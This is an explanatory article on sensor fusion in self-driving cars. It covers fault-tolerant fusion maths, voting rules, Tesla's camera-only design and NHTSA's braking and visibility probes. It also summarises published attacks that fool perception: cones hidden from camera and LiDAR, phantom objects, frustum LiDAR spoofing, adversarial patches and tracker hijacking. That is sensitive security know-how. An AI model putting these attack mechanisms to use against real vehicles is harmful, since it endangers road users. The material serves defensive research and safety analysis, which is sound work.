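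In Tempe, the radar and the LiDAR both detected the woman, but the flaw in their shared tracking software made both detections useless. A vehicle is therefore at least as likely to fail as its two sensors are to fail together.

### How many false readings fusion can tolerate

Some fusion methods guarantee something about the result even if up to a fixed number of sensors are wrong in the worst possible way, so they don't need to assume that sensors fail independently. The best known is Marzullo's algorithm, from 1990. Each sensor reports an interval, such as "between 37 and 43 metres", that contains the true value if the sensor works.

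*Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011), a paper on disaster-relief networks, gives the rule for combining the intervals from *n* sensors when at most *f* are faulty. The software finds every point that lies in at least *n* − *f* of the intervals and returns the smallest interval that contains all these points. The result always includes the true value, because at least *n* − *f* sensors are working and all their intervals contain it.

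An interval can contain the true value and still be too wide to use, but a counting argument limits its width. Each end of the result lies in at least *n* − *f* of the *n* sensor intervals, so at least *n* − 2*f* of them contain both ends. If *n* − 2*f* is at least 1, the result is therefore no wider than some sensor's interval. If *n* is more than 3*f*, at least one of the intervals containing both ends comes from a working sensor. If half or more of the sensors are faulty, the width has no limit.

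| Sensors | Most faulty sensors with a bounded result | Most faulty sensors with a result no wider than a working sensor's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |

*Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) tested Marzullo's algorithm and a later relative, the Brooks-Iyengar algorithm, in a simulation of ten sensors, with one to seven of them faulty. Both algorithms performed well as long as no more than a third of the sensors were faulty.

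A vehicle with only two types of sensor has no third type to help identify the faulty one when they disagree. Suppose a pedestrian is 40 metres away, the camera reports 32 to 56 metres, and someone spoofs the radar into reporting 197 to 203. If either sensor may be faulty, the combined estimate has to cover both readings, so it runs from 32 to 203 metres. That range contains the true distance but is too wide to be of much use.

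A third modality helps a great deal. Suppose the radar correctly reports 37 to 43 metres, the camera again reports 32 to 56, and a spoofed LiDAR reports 49.7 to 50.3. The algorithm returns 37 to 50.3 metres. A car that plans for the nearest possible position will brake in time. An attacker can stretch the far end to 56 metres, the edge of the camera's interval. Beyond that, the false reading overlaps with neither of the others, and the result shrinks to 37 to 43. As in the earlier comparison of two sensors, the camera's imprecision determines how far the attacker can distort the result.

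The guarantee requires a known limit on each working sensor's error. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) removes that requirement. If up to *q* of *N* sensors are under attack, its method takes every group of *N* − *q* sensors and measures how far the group's readings are from their average. It then relies on the group whose readings agree best. This method also requires that attackers control fewer than half the sensors.

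A system that averages the two closest readings can still favour a false one. If a pedestrian is 40 metres away and the radar reads 40 metres, the camera 44 and the spoofed LiDAR 46, the system averages the camera and LiDAR readings and places the pedestrian at 45 metres. The error is limited, but at city speeds a five-metre error can determine whether the car stops in time.

These results concern measurements of detected objects. A sensor that misses an object gives no interval, so the software needs another rule to determine whether the object exists. A majority vote among three modalities can correct an error in one of them, but not errors in two.

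Counting every sensor separately can also overestimate *n*. Suppose four cameras, a LiDAR and a radar all face the same pedestrian. Six sensors can tolerate two faulty ones, but a printed patch that fools one camera may well fool all four. In that case, it is more accurate to count the cameras as one sensor, so the vehicle has three sensors, one of them faulty.

### One cone hidden from camera and LiDAR

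An attacker who can deceive camera and LiDAR together exceeds the limit even in a vehicle that also has radar. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed that a single object can deceive both. Their attack, MSF-ADV (for multi-sensor fusion), works because an object's shape affects both its outline and shading in an image and the positions of the laser points that return from it. They used optimization to alter an ordinary object's shape so that both detectors missed it, moving no point on its surface more than 2 centimetres along any axis.

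The team tested four pairings of camera and LiDAR models from Apollo and Autoware, digitally inserting each type of object into 100 recorded KITTI scenes where every pairing detected the normal version. An attempt succeeded only if both models in a pairing missed the altered version, so no rule for merging their finished detections could have recovered it. Both models missed the altered traffic cones and benches in every scene, and missed the altered toy cars, which were big enough for a child to sit in, in 91 to 97 percent of scenes.

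Cao and colleagues also deformed cones at random, by about the same average amount as the attack did. Both models missed these cones in 8 percent of scenes, compared with 100 percent for the attack. The 8 percent still suggests that bad accidental damage alone can make both models miss a cone. The paper doesn't give each model's separate miss rate for these cones, so the correlation between the misses can't be calculated.

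To see whether the misses would lead to a crash, the researchers put an altered cone in front of a simulated car that Apollo was driving at 30 km/h. The car hit the cone in all 100 runs, but it stopped every time for a normal cone. According to the logs, neither the camera software nor the LiDAR software detected the altered cone in any frame. All 100 crashes involved the same altered cone on the same single-lane road, so they show that the crash is repeatable but don't measure how often it would happen elsewhere.

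There is less physical evidence. The team had a test vehicle only early in the project, and its one full-scale test covered LiDAR alone, using a 75-centimetre cube and an older Apollo model. The model missed the altered cube in 107 of 108 frames. It also missed an ordinary box of the same size in 15 of 99 frames, which shows that frame-by-frame miss rates can be far above 1 in 1,000. The researchers tested camera and LiDAR together only in miniature, using a cone less than a sixth of full size, a phone camera and a 16-line LiDAR. Camera and LiDAR both missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the normal cone was detectable at 19.

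The attack also assumes white-box knowledge of the models. That may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because toy cars designed against one pairing of models escaped detection by another about 75 percent of the time, although the pairings shared some models. Cao and colleagues did not test learned fusion or radar. They suggest that radar might make the attack harder, though an object's shape affects radar echoes too. The attack still succeeded about two-thirds of the time against the most effective defence they tried.

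Despite these gaps, the result undermines using the one-in-a-million figure to measure security. That figure describes how often two accidental misses coincide. Once somebody has made an object that both detectors miss, the chance of a joint miss is close to the chance that the object is on the road.

### Two sensors that agree on a phantom

A common cause can produce false detections as well as misses. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated an attacker who spoofs a camera and a LiDAR so that both register the same nonexistent object in the same place. A check that rejects objects reported by only one sensor would not reject this one.

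Khan and Hasan edited 400 KITTI scenes, adding a false car to half and a false pedestrian to the other half, 20 to 40 metres ahead. Each false object consisted of an image patch and a matching cluster of laser points. The detector detected 342 of the 400 (85.5 percent) in the right place, with the right class and a confidence above 0.5, including 88 percent of the cars and 83 percent of the pedestrians. The average confidence was 0.75 for cars and 0.56 for pedestrians, so a planner with a slightly stricter threshold might ignore many of the pedestrians.

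The experiment is weak evidence about fusion in particular. The detector is again PointPillars, which normally uses LiDAR alone, and Khan and Hasan did not run a comparison with only one sensor spoofed. The agreement between sensors may therefore have had little effect on the result.

They also did not build the equipment. A real attacker would have to make the false signals reach both sensors within the same fusion window, typically tens of milliseconds, and keep them aligned as the car moved. MSF-ADV avoids this problem because one solid object affects both sensors automatically. On present evidence, hiding a real object from two types of sensor looks more practical than making both detect one that isn't there.

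### Several sensors of the same kind

Many vehicles also carry several LiDARs with overlapping views. Systems such as Autoware merge their point clouds before detection, so if someone spoofs one LiDAR, the points from another can fill the gap. In 2025, Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues measured this effect in *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks*, using Autoware and a simulated district of Tokyo.

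One study compared a single roof LiDAR with two other layouts. One added a second LiDAR 7 centimetres above or below the first, and the other had three LiDARs in a row, about 55 centimetres apart. In 3,115 scenes, the researchers altered the central LiDAR's point cloud to imitate two attacks from earlier research. One attack moves up to 400 of an object's points to a position behind it, and the other erases every point within an angle of up to 40 degrees.

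Adding a second LiDAR reduced the attacks' success more than adding a third. At full strength, the attack that moves points succeeded about 75 percent less often against vehicles with two LiDARs than against those with one, and about 83 percent less often against those with three. For the attack that erases points, the reductions were about 65 and 83 percent.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Lee and colleagues also report that with two or three LiDARs, the detector still found over 99 percent of vehicles under the point-moving attack, compared with about 30 percent with one LiDAR. If so, the attack success rate should have fallen by much more than 75 percent, unless the two measures used different criteria. The results for pedestrians are inconclusive because, with a single LiDAR, the detector found fewer than 5 percent of them even without an attack.

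The researchers attacked only one LiDAR at a time, so the study measures protection against interference with a single device. To hide an object reliably, an attacker would probably have to spoof every LiDAR with a view of it, which would take more equipment and careful aiming. Extra LiDARs should also help if a connector works loose or dirt covers one sensor's window.

Duplicate LiDAR units offer less protection against conditions that affect LiDAR in general. Two units 7 centimetres apart send their pulses through the same fog and record almost the same view of an altered cone. Wider spacing might help, because a shape designed to escape detection from one angle may be recognizable from another. Cao and colleagues suggest adding sensors at different positions but did not test this.

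## Disagreement between sensors and which one to believe

A car is travelling at 25 metres a second (56 mph) when its LiDAR reports an obstacle in the lane 80 metres ahead. The camera covers the same stretch of road but reports nothing. Either the camera has missed a real obstacle or the LiDAR has made a false detection. If the car can brake at 6 m/s², it needs 52 metres to stop, so the software has a little over a second to decide.

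Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the two readings are worth:

odds of an obstacle afterwards = odds beforehand × *P*(readings if there is an obstacle) / *P*(readings if the road is clear)

Suppose a LiDAR and a camera each miss 1 percent of real obstacles and report a false one on 1 percent of checks of a clear road, independently of each other. If there is an obstacle, the chance that the LiDAR reports it and the camera doesn't is 0.99 × 0.01. If the road is clear, the chance that the LiDAR reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't is 0.01 × 0.99. These are equal, so the disagreement doesn't change the probability of an obstacle. If 1 in 1,000 stretches of road contains an obstacle, the chance is still 1 in 1,000 after both readings.

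The conflict is more informative when the software accounts for a sensor that is working badly. If the camera misses half of all obstacles at night, for example, the fraction is 0.99 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.99) = 50, and the chance of an obstacle rises to about 5 percent. If fog has the same effect on the camera but also makes the LiDAR report false obstacles on 20 percent of checks, the fraction is only 2.5 and the chance is about 0.25 percent.

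Whether 5 percent justifies braking depends on how much more harm a collision does than braking for nothing. For a probability *p*, braking is the better choice if *p* times the harm of a collision exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of braking for nothing. If a collision is 100 times as harmful, the threshold is about 1 percent, so the car should brake hard at night but not in the fog. Slowing gently does less harm than braking hard, so it makes sense at a lower probability.

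### Any sensor, all sensors or two of three

A fixed voting rule is simpler than recalculating these odds for every object. A vehicle with a camera, a radar and a LiDAR could require reports from at least one, at least two or all three sensors before it accepts an obstacle as real.

Let *p* be each sensor's rate of both misses and false detections, with independent errors. The "any" rule misses an obstacle only if all three sensors miss it, which has probability *p*³. It avoids a false detection only if all three are right, so its false-detection rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. The "all" rule has the same two rates the other way round. The "two of three" rule is wrong when at least two sensors are wrong, so both its rates are 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. With *p* at 1 percent, the results are:

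| Rule | Obstacles missed | False detections | False detections per hour at ten checks a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor | 0.0001% | 2.97% | about 1,070 |
| All sensors | 2.97% | 0.0001% | about 0.04 |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | about 11 |

The last column overstates the number of separate alarms, because it counts a false detection that lasts ten frames as ten alarms. Still, 11 an hour would be far too many if the car braked hard each time, so the software also needs evidence from more than one frame.

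A majority can also be weaker evidence than it seems. If two sensors report an obstacle and one does not, the odds of a real obstacle rise by a factor of 99. If those odds started at 1 in 1,000, the chance of a real obstacle is still only about 9 percent. The car should still brake if a collision is 100 times as bad as needless braking, but about ten times out of eleven there would be no obstacle.

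Common causes increase the miss rate most under the "any" rule. If 1 percent of each sensor's misses are shared by all three sensors, the miss rate under that rule rises from 1 in a million to about 101 in a million. Under the "two of three" rule, it rises from about 298 to 392 in a million.

The choice of rule also affects how many sensors an attacker has to deceive. An attacker can create a phantom object by spoofing one sensor under the "any" rule, or hide a pedestrian by blinding one sensor under the "all" rule. The "two of three" rule withstands either attack, but not an object that deceives camera and LiDAR together, like the altered cone that Cao and colleagues tested.

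All three rules assume that a sensor that detects nothing had a usable view. If the software counts a camera blinded by low sun as a vote for a clear road, "two of three" requires both remaining sensors to detect the obstacle, and the miss rate rises from 0.03 percent to about 2 percent. To discard the camera's vote instead, the software must first detect that the camera is blinded, then choose between "any" and "all" for the radar and LiDAR.

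### Why braking for nothing is dangerous

Since hitting someone is much worse than stopping needlessly, the "any" rule can look like the cautious choice. The danger is to the traffic behind. Suppose the driver of a following car brakes exactly as hard as the car ahead, but *τ* seconds later. If the car ahead slows by Δ*v*, the gap shrinks by

Δ*v* × *τ*

Suppose two cars are travelling 30 metres apart at 30 metres a second (67 mph), and the following car takes 1.5 seconds to respond when the leading car brakes. If the leading car slows by 6.7 metres a second (15 mph), the gap shrinks by 10 metres and the cars don't touch. If it brakes to a standstill, the following car needs a gap of 45 metres, so it crashes.

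Frequent false alarms can also lead developers to weaken a car's response to real obstacles. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had built a one-second delay before emergency braking into the car that killed the woman in Tempe.

### Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme

Majority voting suits yes-or-no questions, but it can fail on questions such as where the lane runs, because three systems may give three different answers. In Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme, the primary system estimates the lane's position, for example, and the guardian checks whether that estimate is valid. If the guardian accepts the estimate, the vehicle uses it. Otherwise, the vehicle uses the estimate of a separate fallback system.

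Suppose the primary, guardian and fallback are each wrong with probability *p*, independently. The vehicle gets a wrong answer if the guardian accepts a wrong primary estimate (*p*²), if it rejects a wrong estimate but the fallback is also wrong (*p*²(1 − *p*)), or if it rejects a correct estimate and the fallback is wrong (*p*²(1 − *p*)). Each case requires at least two failures, and the total probability is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, the same as the error rate of two-of-three voting.

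This advantage depends heavily on the guardian's independence. If the guardian uses the same camera as the primary system, or was trained on data from the same drives, it may accept many of the primary's mistakes. The primary system alone is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the guardian accepts half of those mistakes, the vehicle gets a wrong answer about 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.03 percent if the two systems' errors are independent.

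The scheme helps only a little with the opening example. If the primary system reports an obstacle based on LiDAR data, a guardian that uses the camera will tend to reject the report, and the outcome then depends on the fallback. However, the scheme does ensure that a third system always decides such conflicts.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla avoids disagreement between different types of sensor by using only cameras. It began dropping radar in mid-2021 and also turned it off in older cars. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's explanation: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR, so radar was turned off." SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of useful information relative to error. Musk added that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be able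 to do the same. In a 2025 post on X, he argued that disagreement between sensors makes driving less safe because it is unclear which one to trust.

The claim about noise can be true of a particular system. Suppose a camera measures distance with a standard deviation of 1 metre and a radar with one of 4 metres, but the software treats both as accurate to 1 metre. It gives them equal weight, and the combined estimate has a standard deviation of ½√(1² + 4²), or about 2.1 metres, roughly twice the camera's own. If the software weights the two readings correctly, the combined figure is 0.97 metres, slightly better than the camera's. A radar with coarse angular resolution can also confuse a bridge with a stopped truck beneath it. Adding radar therefore makes the estimate worse only if the software misjudges the radar's errors or matches its echoes to the wrong objects. Removing the radar is one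 way to solve these engineering problems.

The comparison with human drivers suggests something narrower than Musk's conclusion, that cameras could be enough to drive about as well as a person if the cameras and software match human eyes and brains. People crash in fog and glare too, so the comparison does not show that radar would add nothing in those conditions.

Developers that use several modalities take the opposite view. TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* reports warnings from competitors and many experts that cameras alone may not be reliable enough, especially in poor visibility. Mobileye built its separate channels on the premise that each can catch what the other misses. On this view, removing the other sensors leaves the camera errors in place and takes away the independent readings that could expose them. The ambiguity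 Musk describes is a drawback of having those readings, and rules like those above are meant to reduce it.

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of the same software with and without radar, on the same roads in the same weather. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any comparisons it has made between versions or configurations of its system, including tests in poor visibility before and after the change.

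### What NHTSA found about phantom braking

One of two NHTSA investigations that bear on the dispute concerned phantom braking, in which a car slows sharply for no visible reason. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the agency had 354 complaints when it opened the investigation in February 2022, and the investigation covered an estimated 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. By the time NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026, it covered 695,000 cars. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) notes that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers.

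NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing document, counts about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, most of them from Tesla's records. It lists no crashes or injuries. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. If the following driver brakes 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 7 to 13 metres according to the formula above, which fits the agency's conclusion that the slowdowns did not shorten the gap enough to cause a collision.

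The document also reports that some behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition from a radar-vision fusion system to vision-only". This counts against the claim that radar was adding noise, because removing a source of noise should have reduced false braking. But it is weak evidence about cause, because complaints also rose and fell with a recall, media coverage and the opening of the investigation, so they partly reflect how many drivers had heard of the problem.

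Incidents later became rare even though Tesla did not bring back radar. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Better software may have fixed much of the problem using cameras alone, but drivers may also have stopped reporting it. NHTSA says it closed the case without concluding that there was no safety defect.

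A car that stops completely is a greater danger to the traffic behind. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so they don't show whether a false detection stopped either car. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same concern about redacted federal records. A system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it.

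### What NHTSA found about driving in poor visibility

The other investigation, into FSD's late or missing warnings about degraded cameras, concerns the opposite error. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency is examining six more crashes that may be related.

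Tesla introduced its system for detecting degraded cameras when it began removing radar. The system has to distinguish a camera that detects a clear road from one that cannot see, as the voting rules above require. In June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023, Tesla began developing an update to the system. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation in March 2026, it did not know which cars had that technique.

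NHTSA (2026) says its upgraded investigation, an engineering analysis, focuses on whether FSD can detect poor visibility and warn the driver in time. This is a narrower question than whether a car needs radar or LiDAR. A camera-only car with an excellent warning system might satisfy the agency if an attentive driver could take over.

In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The letter does not include the document's conclusions. NHTSA also asks for every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and for any effect on the rates of correct and missed detections. The answer could show whether changes that reduced phantom braking also caused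 more missed detections. The agency also wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

The deadline for a reply was 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as ongoing. It also reported that a Tesla had entered a closed freeway that month and hit a parked patrol car. The driver said he was asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed to the crash.

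The nine crashes can't show how much radar would have helped, because there is no comparison group of similar cars with working radar and no count of the miles FSD drove safely in fog or glare. The agency has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, which would help estimate overall crash rates but not rates in poor visibility. It may also not know of every crash, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. The findings do show that FSD sometimes failed to detect that its cameras were impaired. This is strong evidence of a weakness in this system, but weaker evidence against all camera-only designs.

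### False laser points in line with a real car

Neither investigation involved an attacker. Fusion is meant to improve security because if someone deceives one sensor, the combined result will follow the other. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested this on eight perception algorithms, three that use LiDAR alone and five that combine it with a camera.

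The first test used crude spoofing, which adds up to 200 false laser points to a scene without regard to what the camera records. This often produced a phantom car close in front of the vehicle when the algorithm used LiDAR alone, but it succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against some of the fusion algorithms.

Part of the explanation is that some fusion designs contain a version of the "all" rule. In two of the algorithms, the camera first finds objects in the image, and the LiDAR stage then searches for each one only in the matching direction. The search therefore skips false LiDAR points where the camera found nothing, but it also skips any real pedestrian the camera missed.

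Hallyburton and colleagues then designed an attack that passes this check. It works because a camera measures direction but not distance. In the projection formula *u* = *fX*/*Z* + *c*<sub>x</sub>, doubling *X* and *Z* leaves *u* unchanged, and the same is true of the vertical position. Every point along a line from the camera therefore falls on the same pixel. The lines that pass through a car's box in the image fill a region of space called a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off. False laser points anywhere in that region are consistent with the camera's detection of the real car.

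All eight algorithms were significantly vulnerable to this frustum attack. Some added a phantom car. Others allow only one 3D object per camera box, so the phantom replaced the real car and in effect moved it. The vehicle may brake unnecessarily if the software places the car too close, or hit the car if the software places it too far away or in another lane.

The camera worked correctly but could not expose the attack. The frustum attack also evaded defences designed for LiDAR spoofing. One of these defences compares camera and LiDAR detections from the front, where the phantom and the real car overlap.

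The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is but nothing about the perception model, which is much less than the white-box knowledge the altered cone required. Hallyburton and colleagues showed with existing hardware that the attack was feasible, and they tested over 75 million attack scenarios. That number mostly reflects how many variations they tried on recorded scenes, so it does not measure success on the road. None of the eight algorithms used radar, which measures distance independently and might have contradicted the false points.

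### Why camera patches matter in one study and not in another

The frustum attack spoofs only the LiDAR. Cheng and colleagues attacked only the camera, using adversarial patches that more than halved the mAP of two feature-level fusion models. This is surprising because fusion models get most of their accuracy from LiDAR.

Cheng and colleagues explain it by measuring how sensitive each model is to changes in different parts of the image. Their algorithm searches for changes that lower the detection scores, with a penalty for altering more of the image, so the areas it keeps altering are those where changes lower the scores most. They call a model "object-sensitive" if its average sensitivity is at least three times as high on the objects as on the background, and "globally sensitive" otherwise.

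This difference explains why a patch on the road can hide pedestrians from one model and have no effect on another. In one test scene, such a patch made the globally sensitive model BEVFusion-PKU (not the BEVFusion of Liu and colleagues) miss nearby objects. DeepInteraction, which also combines camera and LiDAR features, still detected them. A patch on the object itself lowered detection scores for every model tested.

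In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that the fusion system relied so strongly on LiDAR for 3D positions that camera-only attacks had minimal effect on safety, while attacks on the LiDAR were much more harmful.

The two results are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of fusion. Cheng and colleagues concentrated on models that merge data or features early, in which a corrupted image can alter the features the model uses to find every object. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on Apollo, which uses late fusion. When its camera detector fails, the LiDAR detector can still report an object and its position.

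The attackers in the two studies also knew different things. Cheng and colleagues optimized each patch using the model's own gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker with a Trojan, a malicious modification hidden in the sensor. The attacker can use it to alter that sensor's data but knows nothing about the perception model or the other sensors. An attacker who knew the model might do more damage through the camera than their study suggests.

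The studies also use different measures. Cheng and colleagues reported mAP, which is a poor guide to danger, while Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues looked for dangerous outcomes such as emergency braking and collisions.

The comparison suggests that relying heavily on LiDAR gives some protection against camera attacks but makes LiDAR attacks more dangerous. Adding camera data early can improve accuracy, as the BEVFusion results showed, but it also gives the camera more influence when it is under attack. Developers therefore need to attack each modality separately and measure what the car does, because they can't tell which sensor a system will follow just from knowing that it uses fusion.

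### Monitoring the sensors for disagreement

Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues also propose two defences that use disagreement between sensors as a warning. These are needed because simple checks on the data can fail. A LiDAR sends measurements in packets of a fixed format, so the software can check that the number of points and the time between packets are plausible, but a Trojan can alter the distances without changing the format.

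The first defence is a probabilistic data-asymmetry monitor, which looks for inconsistencies between the sensors' outputs. In the tests, it reduced the success rate of attacks that create false objects to below 20 percent. Even two working sensors disagree on about 2 percent of checks at the 1 percent error rates used earlier, or about once every five seconds at ten checks a second. An alarm at every disagreement would be useless, so the monitor has to test whether the disagreements are more frequent or more one-sided than ordinary error would explain.

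The monitor alone would not necessarily catch a frustum attack, because the camera and LiDAR both detect a car in that direction. The second defence therefore has the camera software estimate distance too. It builds one set of object tracks from the camera's 3D detections and another from the LiDAR's, then combines them. This reduced the rate of safety-critical incidents to below 5 percent across all the attacks tested.

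The protection depends on how well a single camera can judge distance. Suppose a real car is 40 metres away and the camera's estimate has a standard deviation of 4 metres. A phantom at 20 metres is five standard deviations from the camera's estimate, so a three-deviation test would detect it. A phantom at 35 metres is 1.25 deviations away and would pass. An attacker could shift the car's apparent position by up to about 12 metres without triggering the test, although a smaller shift usually does less harm.

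A monitor's alarm may show only that the sensors conflict, and the vehicle still has to choose a response. Slowing down is usually safer than trusting either sensor completely, but an attacker who wants to stop the car can then succeed just by making the sensors disagree.

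## Tracking and the memory of earlier frames

Many perception errors last only a frame or two. If a camera detects a cyclist in 29 frames out of 30, the cyclist was almost certainly there in the other one. Tracking software therefore compares each new frame with an object's track, the record of that object from earlier frames. This removes many brief errors, but an error that gets into the track can persist after the frame that caused it.

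### Predict, match, update

Most vehicles use tracking by detection, in which a detector finds the objects in each frame and a tracker links them across frames. The tracker starts by predicting where each object should be now, usually with a Kalman filter, which combines a model of motion with noisy measurements. A simple filter assumes constant velocity. If an object was at position *x* with velocity *v*, and Δ*t* is the time between frames, the predicted position is

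*x̂* = *x* + *v*Δ*t*

The tracker then matches predictions to new detections, usually by how much their boxes overlap. It chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Suppose track A overlaps detection 1 by 0.6 and detection 2 by 0.5, while track B overlaps detection 1 by 0.5 and detection 2 not at all. Taking the best single match first would pair A with 1 and leave B unmatched, for a total of 0.6. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 is better because it matches both tracks and raises the total to 1.0.

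Finally, the tracker updates each matched track. If the detection is at position *z*, the gap between it and the prediction is *r* = *z* − *x̂*, and the new estimates are

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x̂* + *αr*, *v*<sub>new</sub> = *v* + *βr*/Δ*t*

The filter calculates *α* and *β* from the uncertainty of the prediction and of the detection. For position, *α* = *σ*<sub>p</sub>²/(*σ*<sub>p</sub>² + *σ*<sub>z</sub>²), where *σ*<sub>p</sub> is the standard deviation of the prediction and *σ*<sub>z</sub> is that of the detection. This is the same inverse-variance weighting used earlier to combine a camera and a radar, with the prediction in place of one sensor.

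Suppose a pedestrian is crossing a road at 1.5 metres a second in front of a camera that records 30 frames a second. The filter predicts that she is 2.05 metres from the kerb, and the detector puts her at 2.15 metres. If both are equally uncertain, *α* is 0.5, and *β* settles at about 0.17. The track moves to 2.10 metres, and its speed rises by a third to 2.0 metres a second, because the filter divides the 10-centimetre error by the thirtieth of a second between frames. Later frames normally correct the speed.

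Some detections that match no track can start new ones. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used tracker, ByteTrack, that lets a low-confidence detection continue an existing track but not start one. Low confidence often means that something is partly blocking the object. Under this rule, the distant cyclist with a confidence of 0.4, whom late fusion lost in the earlier example, could keep an existing track.

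### How long to wait before believing a detection

A tracker normally confirms a new track only after the detector has found the object in *H* frames in a row, and deletes a track after *R* frames without a match. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommended setting of 0.2 seconds for *H* and 2 seconds for *R*, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. With these values, a one-frame false detection never becomes a track, and a one-frame miss doesn't remove a real object because the tracker fills the gap with the object's predicted position.

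A higher *H* causes a longer delay. If the detector finds a real object in each frame with independent probability *p*, it takes an average of (*p*<sup>−*H*</sup> − 1)/(1 − *p*) frames to detect the object *H* times in a row. The table compares this delay, at 30 frames a second, with the chance that *H* consecutive frames all contain a false detection in the same place.

| *H* | Chance of a false track, if 1% of frames have a false detection | The same, if 30% do | Average delay for an object found in 90% of frames | The same, if found in 50% |
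|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11 | 0.08 s | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 37 | 0.12 s | 0.5 s |
| 6 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,400 | 0.29 s | 4.2 s |

Requiring six consecutive detections (*H* = 6) adds little delay for an object that the detector finds easily. If the detector finds an object only half the time, as it might with a pedestrian in dark clothing, the average delay is 4.2 seconds, in which a car at 25 metres a second covers 105 metres. A lower *H* would shorten this delay but would also turn a persistent reflection into a false track much more often. Developers can reduce this trade-off by counting detections within a window, such as 6 out of the last 12 frames.

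A long *R* keeps a pedestrian's track while she walks behind a parked van, but during that time the filter only extrapolates. If she stops behind the van, two seconds later her track is 3 metres ahead of her. When she steps out, her box may not overlap the track, and the tracker treats her as a new object and waits for another *H* detections. A long *R* also keeps the track of a car that has already turned off the road, so the vehicle may brake unnecessarily. Jia and colleagues note that real systems usually set both thresholds below the recommended values.

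The thresholds also give some protection against attacks. To erase a car that the tracker is already following, an attacker has to hide it from the detector for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues calculate that this requires a success rate of at least 98 percent per frame, which no published attack had reached at the time. Even that rate is too low to be reliable, because if frames were independent, an attack with a success rate of 59 in 60 would hide the car for all 60 frames only 36 percent of the time.

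However, this protection applies only to an object that already has a track. If a patch hides a car from the moment it comes into view, it only has to cause one miss in every six consecutive frames to prevent a track. According to the table, hiding the car in half the frames would delay its track by 4.2 seconds on average.

### Giving a track a false velocity

Jia and colleagues found an attack, called tracker hijacking, that needs to fool the detector in far fewer frames. An adversarial patch on a car makes the detector miss the car and report a similarly shaped box slightly to one side. The false box still overlaps the tracker's predicted box, so the tracker matches it to the same car and estimates that the car is moving sideways.

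This works so quickly because the filter is sensitive to small gaps. Take a car 1.8 metres wide that is driving straight ahead, with *α* and *β* as before and a tracker that accepts any overlap above 0.3. A box 0.9 metres to one side overlaps the prediction by 0.33, so the tracker accepts it, and the track gains a sideways speed of 4.6 metres a second. If the detector recovers in the next frame, the true box still overlaps the track by about 0.5 and pulls it back. After a second error of the same size, the sideways speed is 9.2 metres a second, and the true box no longer overlaps the prediction enough to match. The old track continues sideways without the car, and the tracker has to build a new track for the real car.

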